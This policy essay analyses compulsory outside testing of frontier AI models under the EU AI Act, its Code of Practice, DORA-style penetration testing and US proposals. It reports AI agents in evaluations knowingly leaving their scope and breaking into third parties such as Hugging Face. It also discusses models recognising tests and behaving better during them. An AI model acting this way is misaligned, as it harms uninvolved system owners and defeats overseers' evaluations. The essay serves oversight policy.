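The EU AI Act's *Article 55* covers general-purpose models "with systemic risk", meaning models capable enough to cause large-scale harm in the EU. Their providers (the companies that put them on the EU market) must evaluate them by state-of-the-art methods, including "conducting and documenting adversarial testing". The Act presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the usual American threshold. The Act sets no minimum revenue, so the duty also applies to a startup with a capable model and few customers.

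The Act does not specify who must do the testing. According to *Recital 114*, an explanatory passage in the Act, providers should test before a model first goes on the market, "as appropriate, through internal or independent external testing". A provider could therefore satisfy the Act's wording by testing only with its own employees.

The pressure to use outside evaluators comes from the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which independent experts drafted and the Commission published in July 2025. Signing is voluntary, but a company that follows the Code can use it to show compliance with the Act. The Decoder reported that the first draft suggested that the AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces these rules, test models before deployment alongside third parties. In the final version, developers appoint the outside evaluators themselves.

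### When the Code requires outside evaluators

The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* requires signatories to complete a full risk assessment before putting a model on the market. Both the company's own staff and qualified independent evaluators must test the model as part of this assessment. The chapter names four risks that every signatory must consider: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; large-scale cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. Earlier in development, a company can run lighter, automated tests without outside evaluators.

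Under one of two exceptions, a company can skip outside evaluation of a risk if its model is "similarly safe or safer" compared with one that has already been through the process or was on the market before the Code came out. The new model must score no higher on quick benchmarks, apart from negligible differences, and the company must know of no other reason to think it riskier. This is sensible for a cheaper, weaker version of an existing model, and it shouldn't exempt a developer's most capable new one. But the benchmarks measure capability, and the July incidents were largely about how models behaved. A weaker model that was more likely to act outside its scope could qualify if nobody had yet noticed the difference.

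The other exception applies when a company looks for qualified evaluators and can't appoint any. The Code gives a public call open for 20 business days as an example of an adequate search. The company itself still decides whether the risk is acceptable, but it must allow for the extra uncertainty. Because there are so few experienced evaluators, companies may use this exception often, and one that offers unattractive terms will qualify for it more easily.

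Evaluators who are chosen get better terms than under most voluntary arrangements. The company must give them "adequate" access, which can include the model's raw outputs, its reasoning and the version with the fewest safeguards. It should also provide relevant training data, past test results, computing power and engineering help. Under the Code, at least 20 business days is appropriate for most tests, whereas Irregular's customers typically want results within 48 to 72 hours. The company may not store or analyse the evaluators' test questions without permission, which makes it harder to train a model to pass.

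All this improves the tests, but it also means more tests with the safeguards off. The Code's security rules require "sandboxes around models", such as virtual machines, but the stated purpose is to stop a model from copying itself out of the company. The rules have no equivalent measure to stop an agent from breaking into a third party's server. A signatory has to consider that danger under the general heading of loss of control, but can largely decide for itself how to address it.

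### Who has signed

The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) lists 28 companies as full signatories, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. xAI signed only the safety chapter. The Commission's list doesn't include Chinese developers such as DeepSeek and Z.ai. Meta has not signed the code (Soares, *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*, 2026).

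A company that stays out of the Code must still comply with the EU AI Act. Without a recognised European standard to follow, it must show "alternative adequate means of compliance", which the Commission assesses. Meta could try to argue that thorough internal testing is enough, and the recital's reference to "internal or independent external" testing would support that argument. The duty to use outside testers is therefore weakest for the companies that refused to commit to it in the Code.

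### What the AI Office can do

Unlike Britain's and America's testing institutes, the EU's AI Office doesn't depend on developers' cooperation, at least on paper. It can demand documents under Article 91 of the AI Act, evaluate a model under Article 92, and require a company to fix problems or withdraw the model from the market under Article 93. According to *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026), these powers cover any company that offers a general-purpose model in the EU, wherever it is based, and the Commission can fine a company merely for refusing an information request.

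Under Article 92, the AI Office can evaluate a model only to check compliance when the documents it has obtained are insufficient, or to investigate a systemic risk, for instance after a warning from its panel of scientists. It can use its own staff or appoint independent experts, and it can request access through the model's ordinary interface or by further technical means, including source code. Experts the Commission appoints don't depend on the developer for future business, which removes the main conflict of interest in the Code's arrangement.

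The maximum fine is €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher (WSGR Data Advisor, 2026). The percentage is higher once turnover passes €500 million. A developer with a turnover of €40 billion could owe €1.2 billion, while Illinois can charge at most $3 million for a repeated violation.

The AI Office made its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, which also reports that providers of systemic-risk models got additional questions about their duties under Article 55. In October the Commission's technology chief, Henna Virkkunen, said the requests dealt with security, external evaluation and monitoring. The AI Office sent requests to OpenAI and Anthropic after judging the documents they had volunteered about the summer's intrusions insufficient,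 according to the Euronews report in Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Sends Information Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026). If the answers are also insufficient, the AI Office will have grounds for its own evaluation.

Some Europeans think this is too slow. *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026) reports that Brando Benifei, who helped steer the Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of the Hugging Face intrusion from a company blog post. Chloé Touzet of SaferAI, a non-profit, told Soares that the first three to six months of enforcement would probably set the tone for years, and that the AI Office should concentrate on the few companies with the most capable models.

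The office may have little choice, given its size. Soares found that its AI safety team had 38 people in July 2026. A year earlier, the experts who led the drafting of the Code's safety chapter had called for 100. The Commission has proposed 38 more posts for the whole office, subject to the 2027 budget. The same drafters assumed that only about 5 to 15 companies would have systemic-risk duties, but warned that hundreds of models might pass 10^25 operations within a few years. A low threshold catches more of the dangerous models but leaves a small staff less time for each one.

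Access wouldn't settle what counts as a good test, either. Martino Lena (2026), in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices*, points out that developers still decide which results are conclusive and when to stop testing, and that nothing requires them to disclose these as decisions. She proposes a public list of such choices that would require each company to disclose what it decided, but not to decide in a particular way. Hungary has suggested putting EU safety teams inside the laboratories, where officials could watch developers make these choices.

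The EU has since amended the Act but left these duties in force. A package called the AI Omnibus delays the separate rules for high-risk AI systems to December 2027, and to August 2028 for those built into regulated products, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026).

### Models that never reach the market

Lawyers disagree about whether the Act applies to the July intrusions. The main difficulty, according to 虎嗅网's *欧盟首次对通用人工智能模型发出信息请求函，聚焦系统性风险* (2026), is that the Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they go on the market. Most of the agents that attacked Hugging Face ran on OpenAI's unreleased research model, so OpenAI has a good argument that the Act didn't cover them.

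The argument is weaker for GPT-5.6 Sol, which also took part and was already on public sale. OpenAI has signed the Code, whose signatories agree to manage risks over a model's whole life, including development before release, and to take account of models they only use themselves. But the Code is a way of complying with the Act and can't extend the Act's scope. If a court held that the research model was outside the Act, OpenAI's signature probably wouldn't make the Act apply to it.

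This leaves a gap at the most dangerous stage. A developer might train a model, remove its safeguards, have it attack test targets for three months and then discard it without ever legally becoming its provider. The Illinois law and the FRONTIER Act both expressly cover internal use, and the EU could cover it too by starting the duties when training passes the computing threshold.

### The ZEW proposal

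Before the Code existed, Rehse, Valet and Walter of ZEW, a German economics institute, proposed a more structured kind of outside testing. Their April 2024 paper, *Using Market Design to Improve Red Teaming of Generative AI Models*, argues that developers' red-teaming typically has no clear goal, that nobody can tell when a model has been tested enough, and that each developer can choose which findings to report.

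These tests are meant to measure how hard it is to make an AI model misbehave in a particular setting. Suppose doctors try to get medical chatbots to give dangerous advice on doses. If one chatbot does so after €300 worth of work and another only after €30,000 worth, the second is much safer for that use, though neither is perfectly safe. A regulator could decide how much effort an acceptable model must withstand, much as regulators accept a small remaining risk in other products.

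Rehse and colleagues would separate four roles:

- The developer supplies the model and pays for the test.
- An independent organiser recruits the other participants and provides the software they need.
- Red-teamers attack the model and earn more for findings that are new or severe.
- Validators decide whether each finding counts and how serious it is.

Separating red-teamers from the people who judge their success matters because developers often ask red-teamers to do both, and those paid per finding have a reason to exaggerate. The reward for novelty also keeps a large group from reporting the same trick repeatedly.

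One objection is cost. CMS's *Legal Issues on Red Teaming in Artificial Intelligence* warns that companies building on somebody else's model may face substantial red-teaming bills. Rehse and colleagues answer that developers who impose risks on society should pay to have those risks examined, just as companies pay for their own financial audits. They suggest that governments could subsidise startups, and add that paying per finding rewards developers for fixing flaws before the test. At €2,000 per finding, a developer that fixes 40 of 50 flaws beforehand cuts its bill from €100,000 to €20,000.

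That saving is too small to influence a company with billions in revenue. A worse problem is that the developer commissions the organiser, so it can save the same €80,000 and get a more favourable report by hiring one whose red-teamers find only 10 of the 50 flaws. The proposal would work better if a public body assigned the organiser, as in the American plan for a clearinghouse.

The method suits tests of safeguards because it measures how much effort a person needs to get a bad answer. It is much less informative about an agent that breaks into a company without being told to, because no red-teamer was trying to make it do so. The Code adopted the idea of independent testers, but its rules on evaluations do not include a measure of effort, rewards or separate validators.

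### How the bank tests work

Financial regulators have more experience than AI regulators of supervising test attacks. The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), which has applied since January 2025, requires important financial firms to undergo "threat-led penetration testing", normally at least every three years. Testers imitate the methods of real criminals or hostile states against the firm's live systems. *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2025/1190* (2025) sets out the detailed rules, which build on TIBER-EU, an older voluntary scheme.

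A public authority selects the firms that must be tested. It starts with categories such as systemically important banks, clearing houses, and payment companies that handled more than €150 billion in each of the previous two years. It can then exempt a firm whose risk doesn't justify a test, or add one outside the categories after considering factors such as how easily other firms could replace its services. The American AI laws mostly rely on fixed thresholds, so they have no similar way to correct obvious mistakes about which firms are covered.

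The test then goes through these stages:

| Stage | Time allowed | Who approves |
|---|---|---|
| Firm names a test leader and outlines the project | 3 months from the authority's notice | Authority |
| Firm writes the scope document | 6 months from the notice | Firm's board, then the authority |
| Outside specialists study likely attackers and propose scenarios | About 4 weeks | Authority |
| Testers write an attack plan | No fixed limit | Firm's control team and the authority |
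| Testers attack | At least 12 weeks | Test leader and the authority's test managers approve any change of plan |
| Testers report, defenders respond, and both replay the attack | Up to 10 weeks after the attack ends | Authority checks the reports |
| Firm summarises the findings and plans repairs | 8 weeks after the authority accepts the reports | Authority approves the summary |

The scope document lists all the firm's critical functions, such as processing payments, and the firm must give a reason for leaving any of them out of the test. For each function tested, the document names the computer systems involved, the countries where the firm uses them, any outside supplier that runs them, and the flags the testers will try to reach.

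The firm hires the testers, but the authority can reject them. An outside team needs at least five references, a manager with five years' experience, two more testers with two years each, and insurance that covers misconduct and negligence. A firm may use its own staff if the authority agrees, though it must bring in outsiders for every third test. Under DORA, the most significant eurozone banks must always use outside testers.

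Attacking live systems could stop payments or corrupt customers' records, so a small control team inside the firm manages the test. The firm's ordinary defenders aren't told about it, so that their response is realistic. The control team must assess the risks beforehand, including those to third parties, and change its precautions if the authority finds them inadequate. Testers report at least weekly, and the test leader can suspend the attack if it threatens serious disruption. Testers may not add systems to the scope without permission. After the test, they must remove any malware they planted and securely delete the passwords they took.

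At the end, the authority issues an attestation that records the dates, the functions tested, any functions in scope that the testers didn't reach, the suppliers that took part, and whether the firm used its own staff. It confirms that the firm carried out a proper test, so authorities in other EU countries don't have to demand another. A bank can receive an attestation even if its defenders noticed nothing for 12 weeks, as long as it followed the rules and produced a plan to fix the problems.

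### How permission reaches the suppliers

A bank can't give testers permission on behalf of the cloud company that runs its payment system. DORA addresses this in Article 30, which requires a bank's contracts for critical services to oblige the supplier to take part in the bank's tests and cooperate fully. The cloud company has therefore accepted this duty in writing before the authority approves a scope document that names it.

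Testing a bank's supplier could also disrupt the supplier's other customers, such as a hospital that uses the same servers. Financial firms that depend on the same supplier can therefore run a pooled test, with one firm in charge and one lead authority. The supplier can hire the testers itself, which gives it more control over what they touch. At least one attack scenario must involve the supplier's underlying systems, so the firms can't shield the supplier by testing only their own systems.

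These rules would settle much of the earlier example of the agent that strays into a bank's payroll system and a supplier's network. If the scope document named the supplier's system, the supplier would already have agreed to the test. If payroll was outside the scope, the testers would have to stop and ask the test leader and the authority's managers to extend the scope. The authority's approval doesn't replace an owner's consent, so a subcontractor that hadn't agreed to the test would still be off limits.

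### Where the comparison with AI fails

A bank can write its scope document because it knows which systems it depends on. Even if OpenAI had listed every machine in its test environment and obtained every owner's consent, the list would not have included Hugging Face, because nobody expected the agents to go there. A developer can't get permission from every company on the internet, so the law has to require that agents in AI tests cannot reach the systems of anyone who hasn't agreed.

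The bank rules also depend on the attackers being trustworthy. The authority checks the testers' experience and references, and a professional who finds a way into a stranger's network will normally stop. In an AI evaluation the attacker is the model being tested, and the July agents often knowingly went outside their scope. One precaution in the regulation doesn't depend on the testers' judgement. They have to provide "scope and date kill switches", which can stop their tools from working on the wrong system or after the agreed end date. The equivalent for AI is a network control that the agent can't alter and that blocks every address not on the list.

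Supervision would also have to be much faster. In July, a weekly report might have arrived after the break-in at Hugging Face. A bank test can take more than a year from the first notice to the repair plan, and a developer may replace a model several times in that period. Instead of preparing each test separately, an authority could approve a test environment and its controls once, then let the developer run many evaluations in it until something important changed.

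Banks have a strong reason to test carefully because they are usually the first to suffer if a test goes wrong. If an AI agent escapes during a test, however, most of the immediate damage may fall on third parties. The insurance requirement is therefore worth copying for AI tests, although an insurer would find it much harder to price the risk of an agent than that of a team of five people with references.

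DORA is a much closer fit for tests that attack an AI developer's own business systems, as Cathedral's uninvited test of Anthropic did. Like a bank, Anthropic knows which suppliers it uses. A law could require testing clauses in suppliers' contracts and have an authority approve the scope of each test. Vetted testers could then look for the same weaknesses with the agreement of every system's owner.

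## Arguments for and against compulsory outside testing

EU law obliges developers to attack their most capable models but lets them use their own staff. Illinois will require an outside auditor, who doesn't have to attack anything. A duty to let outsiders test the model itself would go further than either, and the case for it rests on four premises:

1. Developers have reasons to understate the risks of their models.
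2. Outsiders can measure those risks well enough.
3. Voluntary testing leaves gaps that a legal duty would close.
4. The benefits of the duty exceed its costs.

Many critics of compulsory outside testing accept that developers have a conflict of interest but doubt that anyone's tests are good enough to write into law.

### Who supports a duty

Some leading developers have moved towards supporting compulsory rules. *Required Evaluations* (2024), a summary of public comments on AI audits by the NTIA, a US Commerce Department agency, reports that OpenAI said voluntary commitments should suffice on subjects such as testing before release. By 2026 OpenAI was asking Congress for mandatory rules and, like Anthropic, supporting the Illinois audit law. But developers still want to decide how outsiders take part. The Frontier Model Forum (2025), an industry body founded by leading developers, describes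 outsiders as people who can check a developer's conclusions by different methods or add expertise the developer lacks, and it leaves the developer to choose the mix.

Trade groups were the main opponents in the comments to NTIA. TechNet thought requiring independent audits was premature, and the Business Roundtable wanted companies to assess themselves. The Business Software Alliance preferred compulsory internal impact assessments. These comments are several years old, and the alliance's narrower objection to California's laws in 2026 concerned duplication of national and international standards.

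Think tanks and safety groups mostly favour compulsory testing. *Check Before Launch*, from the centre-left think tank Third Way, calls for a mandatory review of every frontier model before its release in the United States. Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) also wants compulsory red-teaming before release. *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits*, from the advocacy group Transparency Coalition, compares AI auditors to financial accountants and calls them a critical safeguard. The Center for Democracy and Technology (CDT), a digital-rights group, sees the appeal of outside assessment but warns that a badly designed system could "do more to protect AI companies than people".

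Officials are divided over regulation. In mid-September 2026, Roll Call reported in *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) that President Trump still opposed it. The same day, Solender (2026) reported in *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* that Senators Hawley and Blumenthal were pressing congressional leaders for a vote on their AI bill. A Republican objection later blocked a different AI safety bill, from the Virginia Democrat Mark Warner (Belmore, 2026, *Warner vows to keep pushing AI safety bill after Republican objection*). State legislators have been less divided, and the Illinois audit law passed with broad support (Edinger, 2026, *Illinois’ Landmark AI Law Sets a New Standard for Oversight*).

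### Whether developers understate risk

A developer keeps most of the income from an early release but would pay for only part of the damage if the model caused a disaster. Suppose waiting two months for more tests would cost a developer $2 billion in sales, and releasing now carries a 1% chance of doing $500 billion of damage to other people. The expected damage is $5 billion, so waiting is better for society. But if the developer would go bankrupt after paying $50 billion, its own expected loss is $500 million, so it does better by releasing now.

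Some other industries don't leave this decision to the manufacturer. Nicholas Garcia and Caroline Siegel Singh, who proposed the evaluation clearinghouse for the Federation of American Scientists, point out that drug companies can't certify their own products as safe, and that credible car crash tests depend on independent evaluation. They add that AI safety claims rest "entirely" on tests run by the company or by vendors it selects. This is slightly too strong, because government institutes also test models, though they need the developer's consent to access unreleased ones.

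Developers can reply that they have published a lot of unflattering information about themselves. Anthropic raised its rating of the misalignment risk and disclosed that its models had broken into real companies undetected. Some sceptics even suspect AI companies of exaggerating the danger, because a frightening model sounds powerful.

But a company can exaggerate what its model can do while understating how poorly it guards the model. METR's reviewers thought less of Anthropic's monitoring after seeing examples that the company had left out of its public report. Outsiders can also help when a company is honest, because somebody who doesn't share its staff's assumptions has a better chance of catching their mistakes. OpenAI's staff failed to connect the warnings they had between May and July, and Anthropic's first search of its records missed the January intrusion.

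### Whether outsiders can measure risk

This is the weakest of the four premises. The Center for Democracy and Technology says it is "notoriously difficult" to build evaluations that reliably measure what assessors want to measure, and that experts disagree about which risks matter most and how they might arise.

In OpenAI's July evaluation, ExploitGym had impossible tasks and a lenient scorer, so a low score could result from a broken task and a high score from a shortcut the model had found.

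Defenders of testing can answer that tests are much better at showing that a model is dangerous than at showing that it is safe. A model that takes over a realistic network during a test can evidently do it, but a model that fails might have succeeded with a better prompt or a larger budget.

How much a test can show also depends on how often the problem occurs. In the UK institute's July exercise, Mythos 5 went out of scope in 9 of 43 runs. An outside evaluator would need only 20 runs for a 99% chance of seeing a fault that common at least once. But Irregular put its intrusions at fewer than 1 in 10,000 advanced simulations. To be 95% confident that a fault is rarer than that, an evaluator needs about 30,000 runs without a case. At the 100 million tokens that the institute allowed for each attempt on its corporate range, those runs could use 3 trillion tokens.

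Test results also become outdated quickly, as the UK institute found with successive versions of Mythos Preview, so a statute that named particular tests would soon require the wrong ones. Fathom, a non-profit that promotes licensed verifiers, argues that its system avoids this because verifiers must keep updating their standards and methods, and models that fall behind lose their certification. That is a fair answer, but it assumes that the regulator can tell when a verifier's methods are out of date.

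More troubling, a model may recognise a test and behave better during it. In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (2025), Joe Needham and colleagues gave AI models a mixture of transcripts from tests and from ordinary use. Given one transcript of each kind, the best model would have picked out the test about 83% of the time, compared with 92% for people. Models have improved much since then. A model that recognises a test won't necessarily change its behaviour, but recognition makes such a change possible.

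Car regulators have faced the same problem. Volkswagen sold diesel cars whose software detected an official emissions test and reduced pollution only during the test. On the road, some emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides. University researchers helped expose this by measuring exhaust during normal driving.

AI evaluators can do something similar by building tests from records of real use, or by reading the model's reasoning for signs that it suspects a test. Neither method is certain to work, and the second will stop working if models start reasoning in ways people can't follow.

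### What a legal pass mark would do

These weaknesses matter most if the law sets a score that a model must reach before release. For example, if 10 of every 100 new models are dangerous, and a compulsory test catches 7 of those 10 while passing every safe one, 93 models will pass, including 3 dangerous ones. The share of dangerous models on the market then falls from 10% to about 3%. That is a large improvement, but customers would still be wrong to assume that every model that passed is safe.

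A compulsory test can become less effective once developers learn what it contains. They may train a model on similar questions until it passes, without removing the underlying fault. Suppose 10 of 100 models are dangerous and the test now catches only 2 of them. Of the 98 that pass, 8 are dangerous, so a certified model is almost as likely to be dangerous as an untested one, yet its certificate looks the same as before. This can happen without cheating, because a team that fixes whatever the test finds will gradually fit its model to the test.

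Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, warns that when a test leaves out major risks, customers may mistake its limited findings for a broader endorsement. Desai's company sells AI assessments, so stricter standards would probably help its business, but the warning applies equally to its own reports.

Evaluators can make a test harder to train for by keeping the questions secret and replacing them often. But secrecy makes it harder for outsiders to judge whether the test is any good. ARI's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026), which a group of advocacy organisations sent to Trump in September, argues that the framework for the government's voluntary review of frontier models must be public. School examinations suggest a reasonable compromise, in which the authority publishes the syllabus and the marking rules but not the questions.

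Current methods are good enough to justify a duty to test and disclose the results, but not a rule that treats a pass as proof of safety. A regulator could still block a release when a test finds something dangerous, because that result is more reliable than a pass.

### Whether a duty would close the gaps

When testing is voluntary, a developer with something to hide can decline, and those are the developers the public most needs tested. Even companies that agree to testing keep a lot of discretion. *AISN #83* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House accord in September. Desai objects that the accord doesn't define who may carry out the promised assessments or what independence requires, so two companies could keep the same promise with assessments of very different quality. The evaluators' own code of conduct also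 has gaps. Bak-Coleman (2026) found in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* that its employment check misses pending job offers.

The Frontier Model Forum's approach suggests that developers cooperate better when testing is voluntary. Anthropic gave METR weeks of access to its staff and data, whereas a company under a legal duty might respond through its lawyers and hand over the minimum. This could well happen, but a legal minimum would still help with companies that now hand over nothing, and willing companies could still offer more. Anthropic's cooperation also had limits, as it dropped a planned check halfway through.

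A more practical objection is that a testing duty might cover the wrong models. A rule about testing before release would have missed OpenAI's unreleased research model, though legislators can fix this by applying the duty to internal use. They would find it harder to cover small models that anyone can download. *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models* (Matias and Zhang, 2026) cites a June demonstration at the University of Toronto in which publicly available models powered a worm, a program that spreads by itself between devices. Such a worm does not require a model from a large developer. Matias and Zhang therefore want independent incident reporting that extends beyond frontier models, which would supplement a testing duty.

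A legal duty can also change very little in practice. A 2021 New York City law requires employers to commission bias audits of some automated hiring tools, but CDT's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* says its scope was probably too narrow to change what employers do. *Null Compliance* (2024), by Lucas Wright and colleagues, checked 391 employers and found audit reports from only 18. Most of the others may have been obeying the law, because it lets employers decide whether their tools are covered.

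CDT warns more broadly that a poorly designed system can miss the most important causes of risk, ignore the harms that affect people most, or give companies a certificate they can use to deflect scrutiny. To guard against the last problem, the New York example suggests that someone other than the developer should decide whether a model must be tested and what the test covers.

### Delay, fees and smaller firms

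The argument about delay has already changed American policy. An earlier draft of the June executive order would have given the government 90 days with a new model. Trump put off signing it after objections from industry, including the investor and former White House adviser David Sacks, according to PPC Land's *Trump signs AI order reviving the safety review he abolished*. Under the signed order, the government asks for about a month (Defense One's *Trump signs business-friendlier version of AI executive order* (2026)).

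Nobody seems to have published a good estimate of what a month's delay costs, and the cost depends on when the outside testers start. Under the EU's Code, 20 business days, or four weeks, is enough for most tests. If a developer's own final tests take three weeks and the outsiders start at the same time, they add one week. The drawback of starting together is that the developer may keep changing the model, so that the version people buy differs from the one the outsiders tested. Delay also harms the public when a model would help defenders fix security flaws.

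Fees are easier to estimate, though only roughly. The US Chamber of Commerce told NTIA that an AI audit costs "hundreds of thousands of dollars". That estimate predates current models and isn't specific to attacks on frontier models, for which there seems to be no comparable figure. As a rough check, METR's November work took two and a half people 11 weeks, which would cost about $265,000 in labour, assuming $500,000 a year per specialist.

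The cost of outside testing is trivial for the largest developers. The federal FRONTIER Act would require an audit only of companies that had spent at least $1 billion on AI over three years. A $1 million yearly test would take at most 0.3% of such a company's average annual AI spending, but 20% of the spending of a startup with a budget of $5 million a year. Desai wants requirements to match the risk, so that the expense doesn't shut out smaller firms.

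Governments could reduce the burden in several ways. Commenters told NTIA that regulators could share the cost of developing standards, help firms comply, and build on companies' existing internal checks. The European think tank interface wants the EU and its member states to fund new evaluators through grants and competitions. Small firms would also benefit from compulsory testing, because many of them build products on large developers' models that they can't afford to test themselves.

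### Secrets and dangerous findings

Every outsider with access to a model could leak its secrets or have them stolen, and attackers have already targeted METR. One suggestion in the comments to NTIA is "structured transparency", which lets auditors run specific queries on a company's data without getting a copy of it. For example, an auditor could ask how many monitoring alerts went unanswered in July and receive a number instead of the full logs. This protects secrets well but suits narrow questions best, because an auditor who doesn't yet know what went wrong needs to browse the records.

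Some test results are dangerous to publish, such as a reliable way past a model's safeguards against helping with biological weapons. Evaluators can publish the conclusion and give the method only to the developer and the government. The public then has to trust the evaluators, which makes the choice of evaluator more important. There is no useful figure for how often such results leak.

More compulsory hacking tests would also mean more chances for an agent to escape, so a testing duty needs containment rules alongside it.

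### Competition with China

The American government's AI Action Plan of July 2025 described the country as "in a race to achieve global dominance in artificial intelligence" (quoted in the Wilson Center's *America’s AI Action Plan After One Year*, 2026). If that is right, a rule that slows American developers may help Chinese ones. A company that loses a month on every release, and uses each model to help build the next, may fall further behind each time.

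This is a good argument against long delays, but most proposed testing doesn't have to cause them. Outside testers can start while the developer is still working on the model, and testing after release causes no delay. Third Way's proposed duty would cover every company that releases models in the United States, including Chinese developers that sell there. American law couldn't stop a Chinese company from publishing a model's files abroad, but the American government can test those files without permission, as it did with GLM-5.2.

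Whether the benefits of compulsory testing exceed its costs depends mainly on how likely a very large disaster is. Suppose a testing requirement costs the industry $500 million a year in fees and delays. If the disaster it guards against would cost $1 trillion, the requirement pays for itself if it lowers the yearly chance of that disaster by 0.05 percentage points. If the worst realistic case would cost $1 billion, it would have to lower the chance by 50 points, which no test could do. Nobody knows how much a test lowers the chance, so people who disagree about the danger will also disagree about whether to require testing.

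### Testing after release

A test before release can't cover everything that happens afterwards. Users find new ways past the safeguards, developers connect the model to new tools, and companies put it to uses that nobody tested. Volkswagen's diesel cars passed the official emissions test before they went on sale, and measurements on the road later exposed the cheating.

Third Way therefore wants oversight to be continuous. According to Digital Policy Alert's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation signed frontier AI national security testing*, the US testing centre's agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI already allow assessment after release as well as before. Desai praises a commercial scheme that retests AI agents every quarter.

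Repeated testing costs more and would occupy evaluators who are already scarce. A law could limit this by requiring a new test only after a significant change, such as a serious incident, a new way of using the model, or a large jump in its scores. When a developer publishes a model's files, testing after release cannot replace testing before it, because nobody can recall every copy.

### Harms short of catastrophe

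The American frontier laws concentrate on catastrophes, which they define by high thresholds for casualties and damage. CDT's worry about neglecting the harms that most affect people applies to these thresholds. A hiring tool that unfairly rejects thousands of applicants would never reach them, and the intrusion at Hugging Face did not reach them either.

The usual argument for a narrow scope is that evaluators do worse work when they have to test for many things. An expert in biological weapons can't necessarily judge a hiring tool. Many everyday harms also depend on how a customer uses the model, so the developer's laboratory is often the wrong place to look for them. A bank that uses a model to assess loan applications can test it on realistic applications, but the developer may not know about this use.

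It would be sensible to have specialists test the model itself for severe dangers, and to require companies that use it for important decisions to commission their own outside tests. Breaking into other people's computers should count as a severe danger even when the damage is small. An agent that leaves its test environment and copies private code may do only $100,000 of harm, but the same loss of control could do far more harm on another network.
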